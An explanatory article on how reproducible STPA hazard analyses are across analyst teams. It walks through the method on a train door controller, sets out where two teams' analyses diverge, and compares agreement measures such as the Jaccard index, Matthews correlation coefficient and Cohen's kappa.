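# How far different analysts get the same results from STPA

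## What STPA produces and what it means to reproduce it

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for working out how a system could cause harm, ideally before anyone builds it. Analysts describe the system as a set of controllers, which may be people or software, that issue commands and receive feedback. They then ask under what circumstances each command would be dangerous. Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, devised the method, and engineers have since applied it to aircraft, nuclear plants, spacecraft and radiotherapy machines.

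Older methods such as fault tree analysis look mainly for parts that break. In their introductory STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that this misses accidents in which every part works as designed, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. Engineers knew that legs of this kind do so, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software registered a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground.

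STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats a loss as a failure of control, meaning that the people and machines that should have kept the system within safe limits did not, whether or not anything broke. Leveson introduced STAMP in 2004, according to *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). A related method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), applies the same model to an accident that has already happened, so its analysts know the outcome, while STPA analysts have to imagine possible outcomes.

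It matters who does an STPA because the analysis relies on the analysts' imagination. A second team studying the same system from the same documents might find the same dangers or rather different ones. Comparing their results requires knowing what an STPA consists of.

### The four steps, on a train door

A small example that runs through Leveson and Thomas's *An STPA Primer* (2013) is the controller that opens and closes the doors of a train. The handbook of 2018 divides the work into four steps. (The older text reserves the names "Step 1" and "Step 2" for what are now the third and fourth, a trap for anyone who reads both.)

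The analysts begin by settling the purpose. They decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, and which losses they want to prevent, a loss being anything the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the door, the obvious loss is a passenger falling out of the train. Then they list the hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. "The door motor fails" does not qualify, because it names a cause inside one component. Thomas's chapter of *An STPA Primer* has three hazards for the door:

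- H-1: the doors close on a person in the doorway.
- H-2: the doors open when the train is moving or not in a station.
- H-3: passengers or staff cannot get out during an emergency.

This step produces a short list of hazards, usually no more than seven to ten, each linked to the losses it could lead to. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the doors must not open while the train is moving or away from a station".

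The analyst next draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. The door controller has four control actions: open the doors, stop opening them, close them, and stop closing them. To choose among these it needs a process model, a stored picture of the world. The model's four entries record whether something obstructs the doorway, whether the train is moving, whether the train lines up with a platform, and whether there is an emergency. Sensors keep the entries up to date. The diagram describes functions rather than wiring, so the same one would serve if a human guard worked the doors. Every later step depends on the control structure. Tonk, Boussif and El-Koursi (2025), in *Towards applying STPA to autonomous railway systems*, hold that an STPA can only be as good as this diagram.

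In the third step, the analysts go through the control actions looking for unsafe ones. An unsafe control action (UCA) is a command that, given or withheld in a particular context, will lead to a hazard in the worst case. The same command can be safe in one context and unsafe in another. For example, the controller is meant to open the doors, but opening them at speed is unsafe. A command can be unsafe in four ways.

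| How the command becomes unsafe | Example for the "open doors" command | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | No open command while the train stands at a platform with a person in the doorway | H-1 |
| The controller gives it | Open command while the train is moving | H-2 |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or out of order | Open command more than X seconds after the train stops in an emergency | H-3 |
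| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply, because "stop opening" is a separate command | none |

X stands for a limit the designers still have to set. The fourth way applies only to commands that last for some time, such as steady braking.

Thomas also worked out a more mechanical way to fill in such a table. The analyst lists every combination of values in the process model and decides whether the command would be hazardous in each. For giving the open command, three variables with two values each make eight contexts, which reduce to five rows once the analyst merges those where a variable makes no difference. For withholding it, the state of the doorway matters too, and sixteen contexts reduce to six rows. The result is six UCAs for this one command. Software can generate the rows, but a person usually still has to decide which ones are hazardous.

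Leveson and Thomas ask for five parts in every UCA: the controller, the type, the command, the context and the link to a hazard. Written out in full, the first example in the table becomes:

> The door controller / does not provide / the open command / while the train stands at a platform and a person is in the doorway / [H-1].

The last step asks why this would happen. Its output is a set of loss scenarios, each an account of causes that could produce an unsafe control action or a hazard. The train in *An STPA Primer* has two ways of detecting an obstruction, a light curtain (a set of beams across the doorway) and a force sensor on the door. A scenario built on them, purely as an illustration, might run like this:

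> The doors are closing at a platform. A passenger's arm is in the gap, above the highest beam of the light curtain, and presses on the door too lightly for the force sensor to detect, so both sensors report a clear doorway. The process model therefore holds the value "not obstructed", the controller sends no open command, and the doors close on the arm [H-1].

In this scenario every component works, but the controller's process model does not match reality. This is one of four general reasons the handbook gives for an unsafe command. The others are a physical failure of the controller, a flaw in its decision rules, and an unsafe instruction from another controller. Analysts also have to look for scenarios in which the controller acts correctly but the process does not respond, for instance when the open command has no effect because the door motor has lost power.

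The four outputs form a chain in which each scenario traces back to a UCA, each UCA to a hazard, and each hazard to a loss. A reviewer can use this chain to check that every item has a reason to be included. However, omitting a loss or hazard can also leave out many of the UCAs and scenarios that would follow from it. Leveson and Thomas partly address this by saying that an analyst who finds an important UCA with no corresponding hazard should revise the list of hazards, but this works only if the analyst thinks of the UCA.

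### What counts as the same result

Even the train door example has two different hazard lists. Leveson's chapter of *An STPA Primer*, which uses the door as one of several quick examples, lists four hazards: the door is open when the train starts, it is open while the train is moving, it cannot be opened in an emergency, and it closes while someone is in the doorway. Thomas's chapter lists three. Much of the difference is in how they divide the hazards, since he uses one entry for the moving train where Leveson uses two. But unlike hers, his list also covers a train that has stopped away from a station. Opening the doors there when nobody is in danger from fire is therefore an unsafe control action under his hazards, but it cannot be traced to any of hers.

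Whether these two analyses were the same depends on how one matches their items and which kind of sameness one means. Researchers who test methods of this sort use several terms for sameness, which are not interchangeable.

*Inter-rater reliability* is how far different analysts agree when they apply one method to the same case. The everyday word for this is "reproducibility", though some authors call it repeatability. *Intra-rater reliability* is how far a single analyst agrees with his or her own earlier analysis of the same case, after long enough to have forgotten the details. Neither shows whether the analysis is good, which requires a standard of comparison. *Criterion validity* is how far an analysis agrees with a reference analysis, which usually comes from experts. *Completeness* is a stricter standard: the share of everything relevant that the analysis has found, including dangers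 the experts missed. Analysts can measure agreement, and validity if they have a reference analysis, but they cannot measure completeness directly on a real system because nobody has a full list of what is relevant.

Two teams can agree and both be wrong. Suppose both assume that a train door has only two possible states, open and closed, and then fill in every row of their tables identically. Their inter-rater reliability is perfect, but a door can also be partly open, a state that *An STPA Primer* singles out as potentially critical and easy to overlook. Neither team will ask what the controller should do if the door is slightly ajar as the train pulls away.

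The reverse also happens. Suppose the reference is the six UCAs for the open command. One team, worried about people falling out, finds the three in which the controller opens the doors when it should not. Another team, worried about people being trapped, finds the two in which the controller gives no command and the one in which it gives the command too late. The teams have no UCAs in common and each scores half on criterion validity, but their reports together contain all six.

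Disagreement over a single item can also be useful. For example, when a train has stopped between stations with a person caught in the door, Thomas's table lists keeping the door shut as safe, on the stated assumption that the person might otherwise fall out before help arrives. A second team could reasonably call it unsafe to leave someone trapped. Both would want the controller to alert a member of the crew, and designers can see from the disagreement that the door controller cannot resolve the situation alone.

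If the analysis is meant to improve a design, it helps when a second team finds different things, so low agreement is not necessarily a defect. It becomes a problem when someone treats one team's list as complete.

Writers on STPA do not always separate these ideas. ICAO reports in a single short passage that validity and reliability "are not questioned", but it neither defines the terms nor gives any measurements. Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every causal scenario that the older methods found, and others. They add that in some cases, where the analysts did not know an accident had already occurred, only STPA found its cause. The second result is a kind of criterion validity, with a real accident as the reference, although one accident tests for only one path to disaster. Both results compare methods, so they do not show whether another STPA team would have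 done equally well.

The developers of STPA acknowledge, at least in places, that its results may be incomplete. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action (UCA) provably complete, but this claim covers only the column headings of the UCA table, not the entries analysts write under them. *An STPA Primer* says that lists of hazards "can never be proven to be complete" because no formal model exists of the entire system and how it will operate. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013), the dissertation behind the row-by-row procedure for finding UCAs, describes earlier practice as ad hoc. The developers presumably knew the method as well as anyone, yet when they applied the procedure to their older tables, which had relied on expert review to catch gaps, they invariably found missing entries.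 The procedure guarantees completeness only for the conditions that analysts include, and only if they judge each row correctly.

### Why the reader of a safety case cares

Much hazard analysis ends up as evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company that wants to run the train writes it, and a regulator or an independent assessor reads it. The main claim, such as "the door system is safe enough for passenger service on this line", rests on smaller claims that the analysts have identified the hazards, that the design has a safeguard against each one, and that tests show the safeguards work.

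The first of these is a *coverage claim*, a statement that the analysis has found all, or some stated share, of the relevant hazards or scenarios. For the door it might read: "The STPA identified all unsafe control actions of the door controller that can lead to H-1, H-2 or H-3." A more cautious author might claim 95 per cent of them, and would then need to explain where the figure came from. Authors may offer "A trained team followed the handbook" as evidence for a coverage claim, but it is not one itself. STPA's developers have made a very broad claim of this kind. Leveson and Thomas write that because STPA covers software and human operators, the analysis will include "all potential causal factors in losses", which is hard to reconcile with what they had said about hazard lists five years earlier.

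The other claims in the safety case depend on this one. A regulator can pick any UCA on the list, ask for the safeguard, and watch the test, but these checks cannot reveal a UCA missing from the list, such as the door left ajar. The regulator also can't just trust that the people who wrote the safety case looked hard enough. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) describes how the pressure not to find serious problems grows late in a project, until the aim of assurance is to show that the system is safe. She cites the Royal Air Force Nimrod that crashed near Kandahar in 2006. The accident report concluded that those responsible for assurance had concentrated on demonstrating safety rather than looking for unsafe design features.

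Having a second, independent team repeat the analysis is one of the few ways to find what the first team missed. If the second team lists the door ajar and the first did not, the first team's claim to have found *all* the unsafe control actions is false as written, and the reader has reason to suspect that it missed others too. If the two lists are identical, the claim gains some support. How much depends on how independent the teams were, since two groups with the same training, handbook and drawings may well have the same blind spots.

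## Where two analyses of the same system come to differ

In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas specify the form of an STPA in some detail, including the five parts of every unsafe control action (UCA), but leave most of the content to the analysts. Two competent teams can therefore follow every instruction and still write different reports, because they start making different choices before anyone draws a diagram.

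### Losses and the edge of the system

The handbook has stakeholders, who may be managers, regulators or customers, decide which losses to list. The list can include damage to a company's reputation as well as deaths and injuries. A longer list of losses leads to more hazards to analyze. In the handbook's aircraft example, counting the cost of delays as a loss adds a hazard, an aircraft that cannot take off on schedule.

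The same would happen with the train door. If the railway counts only injuries as losses, a door controller that never gives the close command after boarding does nothing unsafe as long as the train stays where it is. If the railway also counts delays, the same behaviour is a UCA, but a team that considers only injuries has no reason to record it.

The analysts also have to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst", and advise drawing the boundary around the parts that its designers have some control over. For a nuclear plant, this puts the release of radioactive material inside the boundary and the wind outside it. For the train door, the boundary depends on who employs the analysts, so two teams can follow the advice correctly and analyse different systems. A door manufacturer controls the motor, the sensors and the software,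 while a railway also controls the driver, the platform staff and the rule book.

STPA analyses of collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, can differ considerably in scope. The University of York's *Considering human/machine interactions* analyses a generic collaborative robot and counts a stalled production line as a hazard. *An STPA safety analysis case study of a collaborative robot application* analyses a heavy-duty arm on a mobile base, but covers only the controller for the base's operating modes. Either team could have chosen the other's scope without breaking any rule of the method, although the robots are different, so this is not a case of two teams disagreeing about one system.

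Analysts who agree on the losses and the system boundary can still identify different hazards. Two chapters of the handbook break down the hazard of an aircraft on the ground coming too close to other objects. In one, Thomas lists ten sub-hazards covering deceleration, acceleration and steering. In the other, Leveson considers only deceleration and lists six. One of her six, that the main wheels keep turning after the landing gear retracts, is missing from his list. From it she derives a requirement that the wheels be locked between take-off and retraction. Both lists are teaching examples, so they aren't a fair test of either analyst, but a team that started from Thomas's list would have no sub-hazard to link that requirement to.

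### When the analysts have different information

In the car industry, an analysis often covers only what a particular contract covers. A carmaker may buy its object-detection camera system from one supplier and combine it with parts from several others. In *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving*, Nouri, Berger and Törner (2023) interviewed 14 safety experts from Swedish industry, who had worked in safety for an average of 12 years, about doing STPA when development is divided this way.

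Twelve of the 14 confirmed that the supplier of a subsystem does not receive the definition of the whole vehicle function, which an analyst needs to decide where the system ends. Eight reported that suppliers usually lack the full list of driving scenarios, which leaves their hazard lists incomplete. Eleven said that a supplier sees only the requirements and information for its own part. If the carmaker and the supplier both analysed the camera system, they would start from different documents, and even a skilled analyst at the supplier would not find a hazard that depends on facts the supplier doesn't have.

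A supplier can try to fill the gaps by guessing. Nouri and colleagues draw two control structures for a camera system. The one from standard STPA, in which the supplier makes assumptions about everyone else's parts, has eight elements, while the one limited to what the supplier delivers has two. They estimate that the larger diagram takes about four times the effort and warn that it may also be wrong. How the car weighs the camera's report against its other sensors depends on things like the weather and the object's material, which a camera supplier may know little about.

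Their remedy, Sub-STPA, lets the supplier skip the search for hazards and start from safety requirements that the carmaker passes down. When they presented both approaches without saying which was the original, 11 of the 14 experts recommended Sub-STPA for a supplier. Sub-STPA would give the supplier a firmer starting point, but the supplier's analysis would also miss any hazard the carmaker missed.

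The interviews have limits as evidence. Two of the three authors work for Volvo Cars, all three had an adaptation of their own to propose, and several questions asked the experts to confirm assumptions the authors had already made. The study is decent evidence that analysts in this industry start with unequal information, but it does not show how far their results then differ, because it did not compare different teams' analyses of the same system.

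### Boxes and arrows

The handbook tells analysts to start with a coarse control structure and add detail. Before moving on, they need at least one controller, one command and one controlled process. Beyond that minimum, they decide how much detail to include. They can show two or three pilots as one box labelled "flight crew". They can keep "climb" as a single command or split it into separate commands for pitch and thrust.

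The diagram also depends on when the analysis is done. A team working in early design can't include controllers that a team studying the finished product would see, because nobody has chosen them yet. In *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot*, Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues (2023) draw on two case studies, of a collaborative robot and an autonomous mobile robot, and stress that applying STPA to a new system differs from applying it to an existing one. They also found practical guidance and real-world examples hard to find, and offer a list of losses and hazards for autonomous mobile systems and a more systematic way to structure some of the steps. Sharing such a list would remove one source of difference between teams, but they might all miss the same losses and hazards.

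Analysts must also decide who controls whom. For Leveson and Thomas, control means making purposeful decisions to achieve a goal, usually with some authority over whoever receives the command. Air traffic controllers control pilots in this sense, even though a pilot may disobey an instruction when safety requires it. The collision-avoidance system in a cockpit also controls pilots in some respects, because they have to follow its instructions, but they adjust its settings too. One team could reasonably draw it above the pilots and another below.

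Leveson and Thomas think such mistakes usually matter little. If a team wrongly draws a command as feedback, nobody will ask in the third step what happens if the command is missing or late, because that step covers only commands. But the team has to ask in the fourth step what happens if feedback is missing or late, and should find the same scenario there.

*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023), a paper on software that adjusts its own behaviour while running, gives the diagram more weight. It says that control structures vary with the analysts' perspectives and that this significantly affects the outcome. The claim is based on the authors' own experience of modelling, guided in part by a standard template, and not on an experiment with several analysts. The two views are compatible, because analysts can still notice an arrow pointing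 the wrong way in a later step, but if a whole controller is missing, no later step will lead them to examine its commands.

### Contexts, causes and when to stop

For the third step, the handbook sets a strict form. It also requires analysts to assume the worst case, so they may not leave out an unsafe command because a backup system would catch it. This removes one likely source of disagreement. But analysts still choose which contexts to consider, and can refer to the weather, the state of the controlled process, earlier commands, or anything else they consider relevant.

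Analysts can also write any number of UCAs in one cell of the table. In the handbook's example of automatic aircraft brakes, the cell for giving the brake command has three entries: the controller brakes during a normal take-off, brakes too weakly on landing, or brakes unevenly so that the aircraft turns. A team that thinks of braking as on or off will find only the first. The handbook does tell analysts to check whether a command could be too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction, but they must first notice that the command has a strength or a direction. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a study of using ChatGPT to help with STPA, describes the search for UCAs as highly dependent on the analyst's expertise.

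The fourth step is the most open-ended, although the handbook sets a minimum depth. In one example, an aircraft lands but its automatic brakes don't come on because the brake controller still registers the aircraft as airborne. Leveson and Thomas mark a scenario that stops there as unfinished, since nobody can fix the error without knowing its cause. They list five possible causes, followed by "Etc.": the wheels hydroplane on a wet runway, filtering delays the wheel-speed signal, a crosswind landing produces conflicting signals, the wheel-speed sensors fail, or the switches that detect the ground fail.

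The team decides how many more causes to list under that "Etc." and how far back to trace each one. The analysts could stop at the delayed signal, or ask why the designers chose such slow filtering or why no review caught it. According to the University of York page, STPA gives hints about causes, but the specific causes depend heavily on the technology and its setting. Leveson and Thomas add a more detailed model of possible causes in an appendix, but call it "almost surely incomplete" and warn against using it as a checklist. They recommend including people who know how the system works and, for scenarios about human operators, a human factors specialist. A team with such a specialist will probably write different scenarios from a team of software engineers.

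The handbook gives no firm rule for when to stop. In its chapter on design, work continues until all the hazards have been "adequately analyzed and handled in the design", which leaves what is adequate to judgement. Analysts who follow guidance for the car industry may stop earlier. According to Nouri and colleagues, the recommended practice of SAE, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards, favours older methods such as fault tree analysis for the more detailed levels of a design.

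Two teams may both report that they "used STPA" when they followed different procedures. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a more formal procedure for finding scenarios, which Thomas presented in 2024 and bases on four guiding questions. In *STPA Guide*, written for the Finnish research institute VTT, Berger (2024) adds practices of her own and points out where they depart from the handbook.

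### How one extra controller spreads

A small calculation with two imaginary teams analysing the train door shows how much an early choice can affect an analysis. Team A draws only the door controller and simplifies its commands to two, open and close. Team B draws the same controller and commands but adds the driver, who has three commands: release the doors so that they can open, order them shut, and take a faulty door out of service.

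None of the five commands has a duration, so only three of the four types of UCA apply. Each pairing of a command with a type is one cell for the team to examine:

- Team A: 2 commands × 3 types = 6 cells
- Team B: 5 commands × 3 types = 15 cells

Team B examines fifteen cells, including all six that Team A examines. The number of cells both teams examine, divided by the number that at least one examines, is 6/15, or 0.40. The teams can't get above this figure, however closely they agree about the door controller, because Team A doesn't examine the other nine cells.

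The number of types does not affect the figure, which depends only on the proportion of commands the teams share, two out of five. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) treats "too early" and "too late" as separate types, which would give 8 shared cells out of 20, again 0.40.

The overlap between the finished UCA lists could be higher or lower, since some cells produce no UCAs and others produce several. If each cell produces one UCA and the teams agree on all the shared ones, the overlap is 0.40. If only three of the driver's nine cells produce a UCA, the overlap rises to 6/9, or about 0.67.

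The overlap can also fall. If Team A had added a platform guard with three commands of its own, both teams would have 15 cells, but they would share only 6 of the 24 distinct cells, an overlap of 0.25. The two reports would be the same length and might look equally thorough.

The difference carries over into the loss scenarios. Say each team writes four scenarios for every UCA and, where they share a UCA, three of the four match. If both had drawn only the door controller, they would have 18 scenarios in common out of 30, an overlap of 0.60. Because Team B also drew the driver, it writes another 36 scenarios that have no counterpart in Team A's analysis, and the overlap drops to 18/66, or 0.27. A reader who saw only the 0.27 might conclude that the teams disagree badly about causes. But the analysts are as good at finding causes as before, and 36 of the 48 unmatched scenarios come from including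 the driver on one diagram and not the other.

Team A may recover some of what it left out. An unsafe instruction from another controller is one of the handbook's general reasons for an unsafe command, so Team A might write a scenario in which the doors open between stations because the driver released them by mistake. But analysts following the handbook should already have dealt with such instructions in the third step, when they went through the other controller's commands. Team A had no other controller on its diagram, so it never examined those commands.

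### Which differences matter

The overlap figure counts every mismatch equally, although some are harmless. The table uses the same two teams to give an invented example of each of four kinds of difference.

| Kind of difference | Team A writes | Team B writes |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The controller opens the doors while the train is in motion | The controller gives the open command at a speed above zero |
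| Level of detail | The controller does not reopen the doors when something is caught in them | Separate entries for a caught arm, wheelchair and bag strap |
| Same cause under another controller | A loss scenario for the door controller: it opens the doors between stations because the driver released them | A UCA for the driver: releases the doors between stations |
| Real omission | Nothing | The driver takes a door out of service while passengers need it to escape |

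Different wording makes two analyses look less alike than they are, but it does no harm by itself. It becomes a problem when people use one word for different things. Pissoort and colleagues emphasise using the right vocabulary. Nouri and colleagues give an example from the car industry, where a "system" in STPA corresponds to an "item" or "vehicle function" in the main safety standard. They see this mismatch as one reason why published guidance differs on where STPA fits. Some guidance places the search for UCAs in hazard identification, and some places it later, when engineers decide how to make the design safe.

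Extra detail matters mainly when one safeguard doesn't work for every case under a broad heading. A light curtain across the doorway will detect a wheelchair but may miss a bag strap, which could still drag its owner along the platform. Team A's single entry covers the strap in principle, but an engineer could read it, install the light curtain and consider the problem solved.

When two teams file the same cause under different controllers, both have found the danger, but they may make different people responsible for fixing it. Team A's version suggests that the door controller should keep the doors closed between stations, whatever the driver does. Team B's version suggests better training or a clearer control panel for the driver. The railway might want both fixes, but it could get neither if it and the door supplier each assume that the other is responsible.

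A real omission matters most for safety, because nobody will design a safeguard against a danger that isn't in the analysis. Some omissions are harmless to passengers, such as when a team leaves out delays because its client asked only about injuries.

An analyst can tell an omission from the other kinds of difference by turning the item into a constraint, as the handbook does with every UCA, and checking whether the other team's constraints already require the same thing. Team A's report has an equivalent for "The controller must not give the open command at a speed above zero" but not for "The driver must not take a door out of service while passengers need it to escape", so only the latter is an omission.

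This check still takes judgement. Suppose one team writes that the doors must not open unless the train is in a station, and the other writes that they must not open unless the train is lined up with the platform. A train that overshoots by one carriage is still in the station, so the first team's constraint would allow its front doors to open onto the track. A reviewer could easily treat the two constraints as the same rule in different words.

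## How agreement between analyses is measured

Every score for agreement between two analyses depends on someone's count of the entries that both contain. Even a careful reader could miscount entries such as the two rules about opening the doors, one tied to the station and the other to the platform.

Suppose Team A lists 20 unsafe control actions (UCAs) for a train and Team B lists 25. A colleague compares the lists and finds 10 matches, leaving 10 UCAs that only Team A listed and 15 that only Team B listed.

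### Deciding which entries match

The number of matches depends on how strict the colleague is. With a looser rule, she might accept 15 pairs. The teams would then share 15 of 30 distinct entries instead of 10 of 35, and their agreement would rise from 0.29 to 0.50 without any change to either team's entries.

One way to loosen the rule is to ignore detail. In the earlier example, one team had a single entry for anything caught in the door, and the other team had three. The teams share one entry out of three if each entry may match only one other, but they agree completely if the single entry may match all three. An even looser rule would match any two UCAs that involve the same command and the same one of the four ways it can be unsafe. Under that rule, braking during take-off and braking unevenly would count as the same entry in the handbook's example of automatic aircraft brakes.

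Software can apply a matching rule consistently even if the rule is poor. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which large language models carry out an STPA and a program compares the results from different models. At first the program compared identifiers, and it reported 100 per cent disagreement when two models had used different names for the same controllers. The researchers changed it to compare words instead. The program now drops common words such as "the", divides the number of words two entries share by the total number of distinct words in both, and pairs the entries if the result is above 0.4. When the researchers checked this rule against a second program that compares the meaning of sentences, the word-based rule gave match rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower for losses, hazards, UCAs and constraints. The check compares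 one program with another, so it does not establish which pairs a safety engineer would accept.

A word-based rule can miss real matches and produce false ones. "The controller opens the doors while the train is in motion" and "The controller gives the open command at a speed above zero" describe the same danger, but they share only about one word in ten when common words such as "the" are left out. The constraints about the station and the platform differ in meaning but share about half their words, so the program would pair them.

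People who match lists by hand disagree too. The best evidence comes from usability testing, in which evaluators list the problems people have with a website or program. Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2008), in *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions*, had 52 novice evaluators each use one of four techniques to match the same set of problem descriptions. One technique was to group problems with similar solutions, which resembles the test of comparing safety constraints. Evaluators using different techniques found different numbers of matches and grouped different problems together.

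In a related experiment, Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novices match problems individually and in teams, and had ten experts match the same problems independently. All three ways of matching gave similar levels of agreement between evaluators, but individuals, teams and experts "fundamentally disagree about which problems are similar". The researchers suggest dropping the assumption that a correct matching exists.

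STPA results may be easier to match than usability problems, at least the unsafe control actions (UCAs) from its third step. Lavery, Cockton and Atkinson argued in *Comparison of evaluation methods using structured usability problem reports* (1997) that matching procedures lacked rigour, and proposed a structured format for problem reports. UCAs already have a structure, so a matcher can compare controller with controller and command with command, and mainly has to judge whether the contexts match. The link to a hazard helps less, because two teams may use the label H-2 for different hazards, and the matcher has to pair the hazards first. Loss scenarios have a less strict form, so their scores probably depend more on who does the matching.

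### Checking the matching

A study can test how reliably it matches entries from different teams by having two people do the matching separately, without knowing which team wrote which entry. They should compare the individual pairs they accept, because two people can accept the same number of pairs but disagree about which entries match.

A list of 20 entries and a list of 25 form 500 possible pairs. Suppose two matchers each accept ten pairs, but only seven are the same. Their totals are identical, and they agree about 494 of the 500 pairs, or 98.8 per cent, because most pairs are obviously unrelated. But of the 13 pairs that at least one matcher accepted, both accepted only seven, or 54 per cent.

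Because of this disagreement, the teams' original score of 0.29 is less precise than it looks. If only the seven undisputed pairs count, the teams share 7 of 38 distinct entries, or 0.18. If all 13 pairs count, and no entry appears in more than one pair, they share 13 of 32, or 0.41.

Two matchers can also make the same mistake, so the experimenter might plant some test cases. She could reword a few of Team A's entries, add them to Team B's list, and see whether the matchers pair them with the originals. She could also add a few near misses, like the station and platform rules, to see whether the matchers pair entries that mean different things. She would have to remove all the planted entries before calculating the score.

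### Measuring the overlap

Once the matches are agreed, the obvious score is the *percentage overlap*. Several calculations go by this name, and they give different results for the same two lists.

| Calculation | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Team A's entries that Team B also has | 10/20 | 0.50 |
| Share of Team B's entries that Team A also has | 10/25 | 0.40 |
| F-measure, or F1: twice the matches, divided by the total length of both lists | 20/45 | 0.44 |
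| Jaccard index: entries both teams have, divided by entries either team has | 10/35 | 0.29 |

Tetteh and colleagues divide the number of matches by the length of the longer list, which again gives 0.40 here. Reports of "50 per cent overlap" and "29 per cent" may therefore describe exactly the same result.

The *Jaccard index* is the clearest of these for two teams of equal standing, because it counts every entry that either team found and gives neither list priority. Usability researchers call it "any-2 agreement". Lewis and Sauro, in *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, explain that when there are more than two evaluators, researchers calculate it for every pair (six pairs for four teams) and take the average. They add that nobody has published a standard error for it, so researchers have no ready-made way to calculate a margin of error.

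Different patterns of overlap can produce the same Jaccard index. If Team B had found all 20 of Team A's UCAs and five more, the index would be 20/25, or 0.80. Two teams that each list 18 UCAs and share 16 also score 0.80. In the first case Team A adds no UCAs to Team B's list, while in the second each team found some that the other missed. A reader needs the three counts to tell these cases apart.

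The average share of all known UCAs that each team found overstates how far the teams agree. Team A found 20 of the 35 known UCAs and Team B found 25, an average of 64 per cent. But the average would be 50 per cent even if the two lists had nothing in common, because the only known UCAs are the ones these teams found.

### Treating one list as the answer key

Researchers in ergonomics often use scores from signal detection theory, a framework for judging yes-or-no decisions. They take one analysis as the reference and ask how well the other predicts it. With Team B's list as the reference, every possible UCA falls into one of four groups:

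| | Team B lists it | Team B does not list it |
|---|---|---|
| Team A lists it | Hit (H): 10 | False alarm (FA): 10 |
| Team A does not list it | Miss (M): 15 | Correct rejection (CR): unknown |

The *hit rate* is the share of the reference list that the other team found:

> Hit rate = H/(H + M) = 10/25 = 0.40

With Team A's list as the reference, it would be 10/20, or 0.50. The *false alarm rate* is the share of entries absent from the reference that the other team listed anyway:

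> False alarm rate = FA/(FA + CR)

A "false alarm" is a mistake only if the reference is right. If the reference is another team's list, the false alarm may be a danger that team overlooked. Expert references can have such gaps too. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) compares a language model's links between hazards and losses with those in the STPA handbook, and claims that the model can find links the handbook's experts missed.

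The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) combines all four counts:

> MCC = (H·CR − FA·M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no relationship between the lists. It stays the same whichever team's list is treated as the reference, while the hit rate usually changes. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), a study of CAST and two other methods, describes MCC as more informative than F1 because it takes account of correct rejections. McCormack, Read and Hulme also use MCC, along with the hit and false alarm rates, to compare STPA with a benchmark analysis in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*.

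### The count nobody has

To calculate MCC for the two teams, the experimenter has to say how many UCAs both of them correctly left out. Suppose she decides that 100 UCAs were possible. The teams listed 35 between them, so there are 65 correct rejections:

> MCC = (10·65 − 10·15)/√(20·25·75·80) = 500/1,732 = 0.29

If she decides that 1,000 were possible, there are 965 correct rejections, and the same lists score much higher:

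> MCC = (10·965 − 10·15)/√(20·25·975·980) = 9,500/21,857 = 0.43

The score rises with the number of possible entries because MCC measures agreement beyond chance. If each team had picked its entries at random from 100 possibilities, the teams would share five on average, so ten matches is twice what chance would produce. With 1,000 possibilities, they would share 0.5 on average, and ten matches is 20 times that.

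*Cohen's kappa*, a widely used score for agreement between two people, has the same problem. It compares the observed rate of agreement with the rate expected by chance:

> Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

With 100 possible UCAs, the teams agree on 75, the ten they both listed and the 65 they both left out. Chance agreement is 0.20 × 0.25 for listing the same entry plus 0.80 × 0.75 for leaving it out, or 0.65. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.29. The next table shows how the scores change with the assumed number of possible UCAs. The Jaccard index stays at 0.29.

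| Possible UCAs | Correct rejections | False alarm rate | MCC | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.55 | −0.52 |
| 50 | 15 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 65 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 965 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| No limit | No limit | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

An experimenter could use these two lists to report agreement worse than chance, no better than chance, or moderately good. The row with 35 possibilities includes only the UCAs that somebody found. When items are counted this way, the number that neither person found is always zero, and Lewis and Sauro give this as the reason kappa does not suit studies in which people discover items for themselves.

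The last row has a mathematical basis. Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005), in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*, point out that kappa approaches the F-measure as the number of joint rejections grows. Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, illustrates this with example data. Kappa is 0.675 with 192 joint rejections, and it rises towards the F-measure of 0.849 as he increases that number and keeps the other three counts the same.

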